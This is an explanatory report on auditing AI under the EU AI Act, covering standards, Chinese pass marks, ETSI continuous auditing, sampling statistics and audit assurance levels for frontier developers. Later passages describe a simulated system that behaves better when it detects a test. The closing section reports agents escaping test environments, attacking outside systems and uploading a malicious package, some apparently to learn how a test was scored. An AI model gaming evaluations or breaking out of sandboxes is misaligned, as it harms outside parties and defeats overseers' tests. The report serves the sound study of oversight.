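| Data | prEN 18284 | In development | Mostly process, with data quality as something to measure |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | Measures of bias, plus a process for managing it |
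| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | A feature that an auditor can check for directly |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Information that an auditor can check for directly |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Design features and process |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development | Methods of measurement |
| Robustness | None of the listed titles | Unclear | Unclear |
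| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | Technical specifications |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | Process |

Even the drafts that contain measures or methods of measurement may leave the pass marks to the provider.

The accuracy standard doesn't cover the software company's hiring program, because it is for systems that interpret images and the program reads text. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating language systems, is also unfinished. It is less clear which draft covers robustness. An older sheet from Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness under the second part of prEN 18229, but the committee has since redivided that draft, and the second part is now about transparency. The July list shows 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so work on robustness may continue in one of the others. None of the 17 is specifically about employment.

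In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the existing drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The first standard to arrive doesn't fit the last criterion well, because it covers quality management. But Article 17 requires a quality management system, so one of the standards had to be about the company.

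### The international standards

ISO and IEC had published 44 AI standards by July 2026 and were working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité. Five of them relate directly to auditing.

| Standard | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published 2025 |
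| ISO/IEC 42007 | How to develop conformity assessment schemes for AI systems | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42119 (a series) | Testing of AI | In development |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | What data to include in a report of an AI incident | In development |

The two published standards cover organisations, and the three that would give an auditor more information about particular systems are unfinished. ISO/IEC 25870 could be especially useful once systems are in use. If every provider reported incidents under the same headings, an authority could compare two hiring programs. Europe's voluntary monitoring template does not guarantee that such comparisons will be possible.

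The Commission examined the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its understanding of risk and its overall objective were too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes threats to an organisation's own plans. The European draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people, property or the environment and the severity of that harm. The software company could therefore list a discrimination lawsuit as a risk under the ISO definition, while under the European draft the risk would be the discrimination itself. The difference isn't absolute, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society.

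ISO/IEC 42001 also has practical gaps. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with the older standards in webinar slides. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and only an evaluation of the organisation's performance for monitoring after sale. The organisation can also choose which of the standard's controls to apply. BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains from customers who believe they need both, but the Commission had reached the same conclusion about Article 17.

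### What a company's certificate leaves open

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants, and each tests every new model for bias, records the result, and has a manager approve it. One rejects a model if women pass the screening at less than 90 per cent of the men's rate, and the other only if they pass at less than 60 per cent. Both companies can be certified, so a buyer can't tell from the certificates which program treats women worse.

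The certificate's scope can also mislead. A large company may have only one division certified, or may have its procedures certified before it has built the product in question. Even when the scope is right, the certificate stays valid when the company replaces its model. ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more reliable by requiring certifiers to be competent, but it does not change what a certificate covers.

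Management audits still have some use. The German accreditors' case for repeated visits holds for systems that change after sale, and a company that has someone in charge of complaints and a rule for stopping a bad release will probably fix faults sooner. But these arrangements are only a reason to expect good results, so an auditor would still have to test the current version of the hiring program.

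### Numerical pass marks in China

China's standard applies to services that generate text, images and other content for the public. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, first published the requirements in February 2024 as a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A recommended national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures here are from the 2024 document, so a provider preparing an assessment now would have to check them against the national standard.

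| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
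| Questions the service should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of test questions must cover 31 listed risks, including discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and content that violates "core socialist values". A provider cannot pass both refusal tests with a chatbot that refuses everything, because it would pass the first but fail the second.

An assessor can justify failing a service more easily under numerical rules like these than under a term such as "appropriate". But the provider compiles its own bank of questions, and easy questions raise the score. Two assessors may also disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and a mild stereotype counts as much as dangerous advice.

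The tests would also miss the main concern about a hiring program, which is discrimination in how it ranks applicants. They check for discriminatory content in what a model writes, but a model could answer every question about women politely and still rank female applicants lower.

### Why Europe has no common numbers

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a general AI standard can't set thresholds that suit every sector. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They also think that AI is usually one component of a larger system, so much of the risk depends on what people do with its output. For example, the same ranking error would harm applicants more if the supermarket's recruiters read only the top ten applications.

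Measurement is difficult even within one sector, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random settings, hardware and software versions, but real services run under changing loads and with frequent updates. The Commission's checklist asks for reproducible tests. Bisconti and Galisai propose that this should mean stable measurements, since identical outputs seem impossible to achieve. A laboratory would first measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in ways that resemble real use, and report how much the result changes. For the hiring program, the laboratory might find that the gap between men and women stays nearly constant even though individual applicants' rankings change.

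They propose writing standards in two layers. General standards would specify the types of tests and the evidence to keep, and "profiles" for each sector would add the thresholds. A profile for software that sorts hospital patients could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases that the software identifies) and require its confidence estimates to be equally reliable across demographic groups. A profile for railways could use the same general tests with different thresholds.

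China's pass marks fit this argument fairly well. The committee could set numbers because it dealt with one type of service and had a list of content to prevent. The list depends partly on political decisions other countries would not copy, so the pass marks would not transfer to Europe even if the testing methods did.

The profiles in the two-layer approach would be difficult to write. A recruitment profile would have to state how large a gap in selection rates is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Courts, equality bodies, unions and employers would all expect a say. Until they agree, a provider could comply with a complete set of general standards and still choose its own threshold. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, standards could require a gradual release with close monitoring. The supermarket might begin with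 a few stores where recruiters read every application, regardless of its rank. That would limit the harm and produce evidence for setting a threshold later, but it would also postpone most of the savings for which the supermarket bought the program.

Bisconti and Galisai base their white paper on engineering practice and did not try out their scheme on a product. They argue persuasively that one number cannot serve every sector, but a single sector might still have its own. A profile seems feasible for hiring, where the use is narrow and the main complaint is well known.

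### Who gets to write them

If standards decide how large a gap is acceptable, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of JTC 21 represented companies or consultancies, as Euronews (2025) reported. Civil society made up 9 per cent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The Commission disputes this, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ because of who answered the questionnaire, or because a consultant can also be an "independent". Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the code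 of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

The Commission also argues that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, and some less powerful groups do have influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds some of this participation. It pays an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer association ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for work on all kinds of standards. Those organisations still report trouble with the length and cost of the process.

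In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the committee to publish its experts' affiliations, its consultants' clients, and its minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The group reasoned that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

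The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said drafts and minutes therefore fall outside the 2024 judgment, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This may be right as law, but the public then has a right to read the text only after the main decisions have been made. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the trade union confederation, notes that people who do not belong to a national standards body can comment earlier, during the public enquiry. However, the German edition of the risk-management draft costs at least €173.40, and under the faster procedure the committee may put off considering comments until the next edition.

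The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, and publicised the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but suggests that it use the means at its disposal to make standard-setting bodies more open. One such means is the standardisation request, which already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they include small companies and civil society. The Commission could add a duty to publish the experts' employers and clients.

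## From a written requirement to a pass mark

Until a standard supplies the numbers, each provider has to decide what the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy means. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides this into four decisions: what to measure, how to balance one measure against another, which cases to test, and what result is good enough. Its example is a program that looks for skin cancer. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.8 per cent of the time but misses every case. Counting missed cancers separately from false alarms reveals this problem, but the provider still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found.

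The Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

In January 2026, ETSI published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), which sets out a procedure for making these decisions and then repeatedly checking the results. ETSI is one of the three official European standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presented the method as support for the monitoring duties that follow a sale. TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, as Paul and Nandy (2026) note in *Governance-as-Code*, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

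Paul and Nandy also describe a case that shows why repeated checks are useful. A chatbot drew on 84,000 documents to give advice in a regulated field. Three rebuilds of the document collection over six weeks raised the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, but nobody reassessed the chatbot.

### How the continuous audit works

ETSI's main example is an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for a human agent. The danger is that a customer's name, email address or phone number ends up in a summary or a log.

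| Step | What the provider does | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Collects the requirements from laws, standards and company policy | No readable personal data in outputs or logs, based on the AI Act and EU data protection law |
| Quality dimensions | Sorts the requirements under broad headings | Privacy and accountability |
| Risks | Records what could go wrong under each heading | The assistant repeats a customer's details |
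| Metrics | Chooses something to measure, a threshold and a frequency | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data: at most 0.5%, checked weekly and at each release |
| Measurement | Sets up an automatic test | A language model looks for names, and a pattern search looks for email addresses and phone numbers |
| Comparison | Lets software compare the result with the threshold | 0.3% against 0.5% |
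| Report | Links each result to its requirement and evidence | "Pass", with a link to the scan |
| Conformity status | Issues, adjusts or revokes the status | "Conformant" |

The provider records its choices, from the quality dimensions to the measurement, in one specification. People with a stake in the system review and approve the specification once, and again after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. The same file configures the software that runs the checks on a schedule and after events such as a new release or a drop in performance. If a result misses its threshold, the conformity status has to change, and the next round of checks shows whether the repair worked.

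Oddly, ETSI leaves a risk out of the assessment if the provider accepts it instead of reducing it. A system could therefore be conformant even though nobody measures a risk that its provider knows about.

The audit can follow three paths. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the status itself. In a third-party assessment, it gives the report and the evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits a report from either of the other paths and issues or withdraws a certificate. ETSI imagines a "living certificate" that the certifier's computers could renew or revoke as new data arrive. On every path, the provider proposes the metrics and thresholds, though an outside auditor may have to formally accept them, and the provider's own software collects the evidence.

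Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, had already tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. This was a proof of concept, so it is better evidence that someone can set up such an audit than that the audit catches faults.

### What the sample reports leave out

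The requirement in the support example allows no readable personal data, but the metric allows it in one output out of 200. ETSI explains that zero would often be impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and adds that the engineering team documented a rate below 0.5 per cent as an acceptable risk. These reasons should be assessed separately, the first by the detector's error rate and the second by the harm that real leaks do. An assistant that writes 10,000 replies a week could keep its status while leaking customers' details in 50 of them.

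The sample assessment covers July 2025. The scan finds a rate of 0.3 per cent, so the assistant passes. The report gives neither the number of outputs scanned nor a margin of error, and both matter a great deal. If the scan found 3 leaks in 1,000 independent outputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.77 per cent. With 30 leaks in 10,000, the plausible maximum would be about 0.41 per cent, and only then would the pass mean much. (Both figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence.)

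The requirement is weekly, but the single monthly figure can also hide a bad week. If the weeks are equally busy, one week at 0.9 per cent and three at 0.1 per cent average 0.3 per cent. The denominator is also a problem because it mixes outputs with log entries. If ten replies out of 1,000 contain personal data and 9,000 log entries are clean, the rate is 0.1 per cent, although 1 per cent of replies contain personal data.

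ETSI's other example is a program that forecasts an online shop's sales. Its provider uses the Population Stability Index to check every day whether current data still resemble the training data. To calculate the index, the provider divides the data into bands and multiplies the change in each band's share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old. The index is the sum of the results. If half of past orders were for less than €20 and three quarters of current orders are, the index is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is major drift.

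The provider in the example sets its limit at 0.20. In the first week of August 2025 the index reaches 0.27, after three consecutive days over the limit, and the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The provider has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales its inputs. This usefully shows that the status can be lost. But the index measures a change in the data, and the forecasts might still be good. They could also go wrong while the index stays low, so the provider would also have to compare them with actual sales.

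### Who should choose the number

ETSI requires the provider to justify each threshold by the system's use and setting. Paul and Nandy give a formula for the threshold. It is the result the provider claimed in its technical documentation minus the largest decline it will tolerate, or the minimum for the field if that is higher. For example, a provider that documented 96 per cent resistance to attacks and tolerates a three-point decline must stay above 93 per cent, even if the minimum is 90.

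Recording all three numbers lets an auditor challenge them. A provider can still lower its threshold by claiming less, so the minimum is the main safeguard against a threshold that is too low. Paul and Nandy would take the minimum from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate, and the conditions under which it applies, before anyone tests the system. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept. For leaks of personal data or rejected job applicants, this seems better than letting the seller choose the number. But the authority would have to be willing to say publicly that some number of leaks is acceptable.

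### How many clean outputs support "at most 0.5 per cent"

Suppose an auditor scans a batch of the support assistant's outputs and finds no leaks. How big does the batch have to be?

If the true leak rate were exactly 0.5 per cent, each output would have a 0.995 chance of being clean. The chance that *n* independent outputs are all clean would be 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor wants this to be at most 5 per cent, so that an assistant at or above the limit would rarely produce a clean batch:

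0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The auditor therefore needs 598 clean outputs. A quick approximation, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) also uses, is that *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3/*n*. If the auditor picks the outputs at random, the number needed is practically the same whether the assistant writes ten thousand replies a month or ten million.

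The 95 per cent describes how reliable the procedure is, not the chance that this particular assistant is under the limit. That chance would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand.

A single leak raises the requirement to about 950 outputs. Good systems can also easily fail a small test. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2 per cent, well under the limit, has only about a 30 per cent chance of producing 598 outputs without a leak. With 2,400 outputs and up to six leaks allowed, it would pass about four times in five, while an assistant at the limit would still pass less than 5 per cent of the time. The provider of a good system therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

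ETSI's specification does not set a minimum sample size or a confidence level. It requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty and recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variation, but its software compares the measured value directly with the threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has a better rule, under which a system passes only if the whole margin of error is on the right side of the threshold. A system with 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs would not pass under this rule.

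Sampling becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system, though they did not certify a real one, and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that supporting a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula, which would require more than two billion billion runs at 99 per cent confidence.

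Proof can replace some of the sampling. If nine tenths of the assistant's replies are fixed texts that cannot contain customers' details, only the remaining tenth needs to be sampled. An overall leak rate of 0.5 per cent corresponds to 5 per cent within that tenth, so 59 clean outputs from it are enough.

The sample also has to resemble real use. Suppose the assistant leaks in 1 per cent of billing tickets and 0.1 per cent of technical ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 0.55 per cent, and the assistant fails. The true rate is 0.28 per cent if a fifth of real tickets are about billing, and 0.82 per cent if four fifths are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight existing tests to match real use, given an estimate of how often each kind of case occurs.

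### Outputs that resemble one another

The figure of 598 assumes that each output is a separate piece of evidence. Outputs often come in families, such as ten replies to slightly reworded versions of one complaint. If the assistant handles one version safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction. The auditor divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. The correlation ranges from 0 for unrelated outputs to 1 for outputs that always leak or stay clean together. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 598 outputs are then equivalent to about 162 independent ones, and finding no leaks supports only the claim that the leak rate is at most 1.8 per cent.

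Kaur warns that this is a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the leak rate varies from group to group. With the same figures, that model gives a limit of about 1.2 per cent, which is lower than the simple correction gives but still more than double the pass mark. To get back to 0.5 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,400 clean outputs under the beta-binomial model and about 2,200 under the simple correction. Choosing more varied tickets would usually be cheaper.

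Developers can easily leave this information out of published results. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, generating five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It reported that four of the prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. The share of bad responses is what matters to users, since they receive responses, but Kaur found that nobody could calculate it from the document Anthropic published. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none with the information needed to correct for related cases.

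### A detector that makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the scanner is always right. The two assistants below have very different leak rates, and each has its own scanner.

| In 10,000 outputs | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True leak rate | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Real leaks | 20 | 80 |
| Leaks the scanner catches | 18 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| Clean outputs it flags by mistake | 30 (0.3%) | 0 |
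| Reported leak rate | 0.48% | 0.48% |

Both assistants pass at 0.5 per cent, though B leaks four times as often as A and is well over the limit.

A larger sample doesn't help. A million independent outputs from B would narrow the margin of error enough for the auditor to declare with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.5 per cent. But that would be the rate of leaks reported by the scanner, and the actual rate would be 0.5 per cent or higher.

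The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged outputs. Of the 48 from A, they would find that 18 were real leaks, whereas all 48 from B would be. Even so, B would still seem to pass, because nobody would have seen the 32 leaks that its scanner missed. To estimate those, the provider can plant invented names and phone numbers in a set of outputs and count how many the scanner finds. The auditor can then correct the reported rate:

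true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of leaks caught − false-alarm rate)

For A this gives (0.48 − 0.3) / (90 − 0.3), or 0.2 per cent, and for B it gives 0.48 / 60, or 0.8 per cent, with all inputs in percentages. The correction depends on accurate inputs. If the false-alarm rate of A's scanner on clean outputs were actually 0.4 per cent, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.09 per cent. Planted details also have to be as hard to find as real ones, so they should include unusual names and misspelt addresses.

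A scan that produces no alerts must also be corrected for the leaks the scanner misses. If the scanner catches 60 per cent of leaks, the auditor needs 998 outputs without an alert to support the 0.5 per cent limit.

ETSI requires providers to consider the errors of any AI they use as a testing tool, which would cover the model that looks for names. ETSI's sample record of the measurement lists the scanner's methods, its inputs and how long to keep the evidence, but no error rates.

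### Checking every week

The more often a system is checked, the more likely it is that at least one result will be wrong by chance. Suppose a good assistant has a 5 per cent chance of failing each weekly check through bad luck. The chance that it passes 52 independent checks is 0.95⁵², or about 7 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore about 93 per cent, even before counting the extra checks at each release.

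Repeated testing also raises the chance of passing a system that should fail. If an assistant just over the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, and its provider can retest it until it passes, it will probably be declared conformant by the end of the year.

One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent across the year, allowing each weekly check an error of about 0.1 per cent. Limiting false passes this way requires 1,386 clean outputs each week instead of 598. If the same limit is applied to false alarms, the provider must wait for stronger evidence before acting, so real leaks go on for longer. A provider could also test a fresh sample before withdrawing the status. The probability of failing both tests by chance would be 0.25 per cent each week, or about 12 per cent over a year. This works only if the second sample is independent of the first. The three bad days in the sales-forecasting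 example probably were not independent, because a change in customers' behaviour tends to persist.

Statisticians have also developed tests that let the auditor check the results at any time. Such a test can be understood as a bet against the provider. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which doubles with each leak and shrinks by about half a per cent with each clean output. If the true leak rate is 0.5 per cent or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable to the auditor, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent. The drawback is delay, since if the true rate were 1 per cent from the start, the stake would take more than 1,500 outputs on average to reach 20.

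deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a related problem, in which a system loses its approval and has to qualify again 24 times. Some versions of the system were good, and the others failed at exactly the limit. The simulation compared three ways of spending an "error budget", meaning the total risk of wrong approvals that a regulator will accept.

| Rule | Good versions approved | Runs with at least one wrong approval | Approximate share of approvals that were wrong |
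|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error at each attempt | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Permit the same error every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing: approvals earn more budget, refusals use it up | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving the permitted error at each attempt keeps wrong approvals rare, but after about the fifteenth attempt almost nothing can pass. With the assistant's 0.5 per cent limit, the tenth attempt would need 1,981 clean outputs. The paper favours alpha-investing for long-lived systems because it guarantees a limit on the share of approvals that are wrong. In this simulation, though, permitting the same error every time did better on all three measures. The argument for alpha-investing is that its guarantee would still hold if there were many more bad versions.

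### Conformance as a rate with an expiry date

The error budget is part of a larger proposal that deVadoss published in October 2026. A provider would make a limited claim about its system, in place of a simple verdict that the system conforms or does not. For the support assistant, the claim might be that this exact version, handling this mix of tickets, leaks personal data in fewer than 0.5 per cent of outputs, and that an audit supports this at 95 per cent confidence. The claim would lapse after 100,000 outputs, or earlier if the monitoring raised an alarm or the provider changed the system, and human agents would then write the replies.

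deVadoss objects that the AI Act does not specify how confident an assessor must be or how long a conclusion lasts. The second part is true only of systems whose providers assess themselves, since certificates from notified bodies do expire.

The claim covers only a frozen version of the system. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools would void the claim, whereas the AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The proposal's stricter rule would have caught the chatbot whose documents changed, if the documents counted as part of the version, but it would also have required a new audit after every rebuild. A support assistant whose help pages change daily would need at least 598 clean outputs a day. The provider would need some way to show that small changes are harmless, and the proposal does not include one.

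The provider also declares the mix of cases on which the auditor will test the system, so it has an incentive to declare an easy one. In deVadoss's simulations, doing this raised the chance of approval for providers whose systems failed too often from 0.2 per cent to 46 per cent. deVadoss proposes a fine that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one. A heavy enough fine brought wrong approvals back to about 0.2 per cent. However, the fine only works if someone other than the provider can see the real traffic. deVadoss suggests cloud companies and app stores, but they may have an interest in keeping the provider as a customer.

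A system might also behave better when it detects a test. In one simulation, a system with a failure rate of 6 per cent, against a limit of 5, detected every test and failed 60 per cent less often during them. It was approved 74 per cent of the time. The proposal therefore draws the sample from real use. The auditor chooses at random which cases to examine, seals the choice cryptographically before the cases arrive, and reveals it afterwards. This reduced wrong approvals to 0.2 per cent. For the support assistant, however, it would mean letting an auditor read real customers' tickets, which is a privacy risk.

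An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of users. Suppose a system fails 15 per cent of the time for 1 per cent of users and 2 per cent of the time for everyone else. It would still pass an audit of 400 cases with a 5 per cent limit 85 per cent of the time. Checking the small group would take about 31,200 cases by random sampling, but only 312 if the auditor can select the group's cases directly, so it helps to decide in advance which groups to check.

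Withdrawing a system also has costs. In another simulation, a system began failing in a fifth of cases, and handing its work to a substitute cut failures from 220 to 41 over 2,000 tasks. But if the substitute cost more per task than 0.19 times the harm from one failure, the total loss was greater than if the faulty system had kept running. Regulators who count only incidents would miss this loss. The comparison treats all failures as equally harmful, which is hard to accept for personal data, where one leaked address might embarrass a customer and another might help a stalker find someone.

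All these results come from simulations with invented systems. deVadoss proposes a trial on a real software agent, with at least twenty rounds of withdrawal and requalification, and says what results would count against the scheme. The trial would use tasks that a computer can mark reliably so, like the simulations, it would not test what happens when the detector makes mistakes. Assistant B has a leak rate of 0.8 per cent, but a scanner that misses two leaks in five would put it at about 0.48 per cent. It could therefore win approval at 0.5 per cent even with an honest mix of tickets, a sealed sample, a frozen version and an expiry date. A claim of this kind would also have to state how many planted leaks the scanner found.

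## How much access and independence an auditor needs

An auditor needs the provider's permission to plant leaks and count how many a scanner misses, or to draw a fair sample of real support tickets. The provider often chooses and pays the auditor too. This dependence matters most with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A hiring program and a support assistant may both run on one developer's model, yet outsiders see little of how that company builds, tests or guards it.

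### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits of these companies by how much confidence the audits' conclusions deserve, as the Common Criteria do for security products. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | A possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
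| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, with safety filters on or off, plus a little inside information | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules |
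| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models from the inside, any process or decision, all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them |

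Suppose a developer says that a safety committee approves every release. At level 1, the auditor reads a description of the committee. At level 2, the auditor reads its decisions and asks engineers whether the committee has ever refused anything. At level 3, the auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them.

Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice in January 2026. Outside assessors mostly tested models for dangerous abilities, under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer. They rarely saw how a company made decisions or which systems it used only internally, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. In some other industries, work as limited as level 1 would not count as an audit. The field had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff. A few projects had gone a little further. For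 example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of one company's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Audits at levels 3 and 4 need tools that do not yet work well enough. To rule out a secret training run, a level 3 auditor has to account for the company's computing power, which is technically difficult. Level 4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has been running, and enough inspectors to staff several independent teams. The paper estimated that level 3 would be possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and level 4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. It recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 4 audits might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

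The levels are based on reasoning and comparisons with other industries. Nobody yet knows how many more faults a level 2 audit would find than a level 1 audit, or whether the difference would justify the price.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company that made it. A frontier developer has many versions of its models at once, and an internal one may have wider permissions than the public product, so an audit of the flagship alone would miss it. The flagship also changes whenever engineers relax a filter or connect a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm as part of an automated chain of tasks. A company can also guard its public interface well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, exposed on its research servers, where a thief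 could take them and run the model without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Examining governance matters partly because it helps the auditor judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a test report is weaker evidence if its writer would have lost a bonus for delaying the release.

A company-wide audit that only checked procedures could have the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the auditor still has to test the models. Testing them takes specialists in biology, computer security and management, and few organisations employ all of them. The proposal would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors, but the lead auditor would remain responsible for the whole conclusion.

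### Break-ins during tests

Several incidents between July and September 2026 support the case for auditing more than the product. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

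Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate case. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026).

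These case reports show that such break-ins can happen at several companies, but not how often they happen. Anthropic investigated itself, while OpenAI's case had an outside investigator.

In all of these cases, the harm to outsiders came from a test, not a sale. A check required when a model goes on sale comes too late to prevent harm from tests during development. If the model is already on sale, the check may examine the version customers use, which has restrictions that the test version lacks. Tests for dangerous abilities are also a normal part of checking a model before release, so a law that required more of them without also requiring secure test environments could cause more break-ins, including by models in an auditor's own laboratory.

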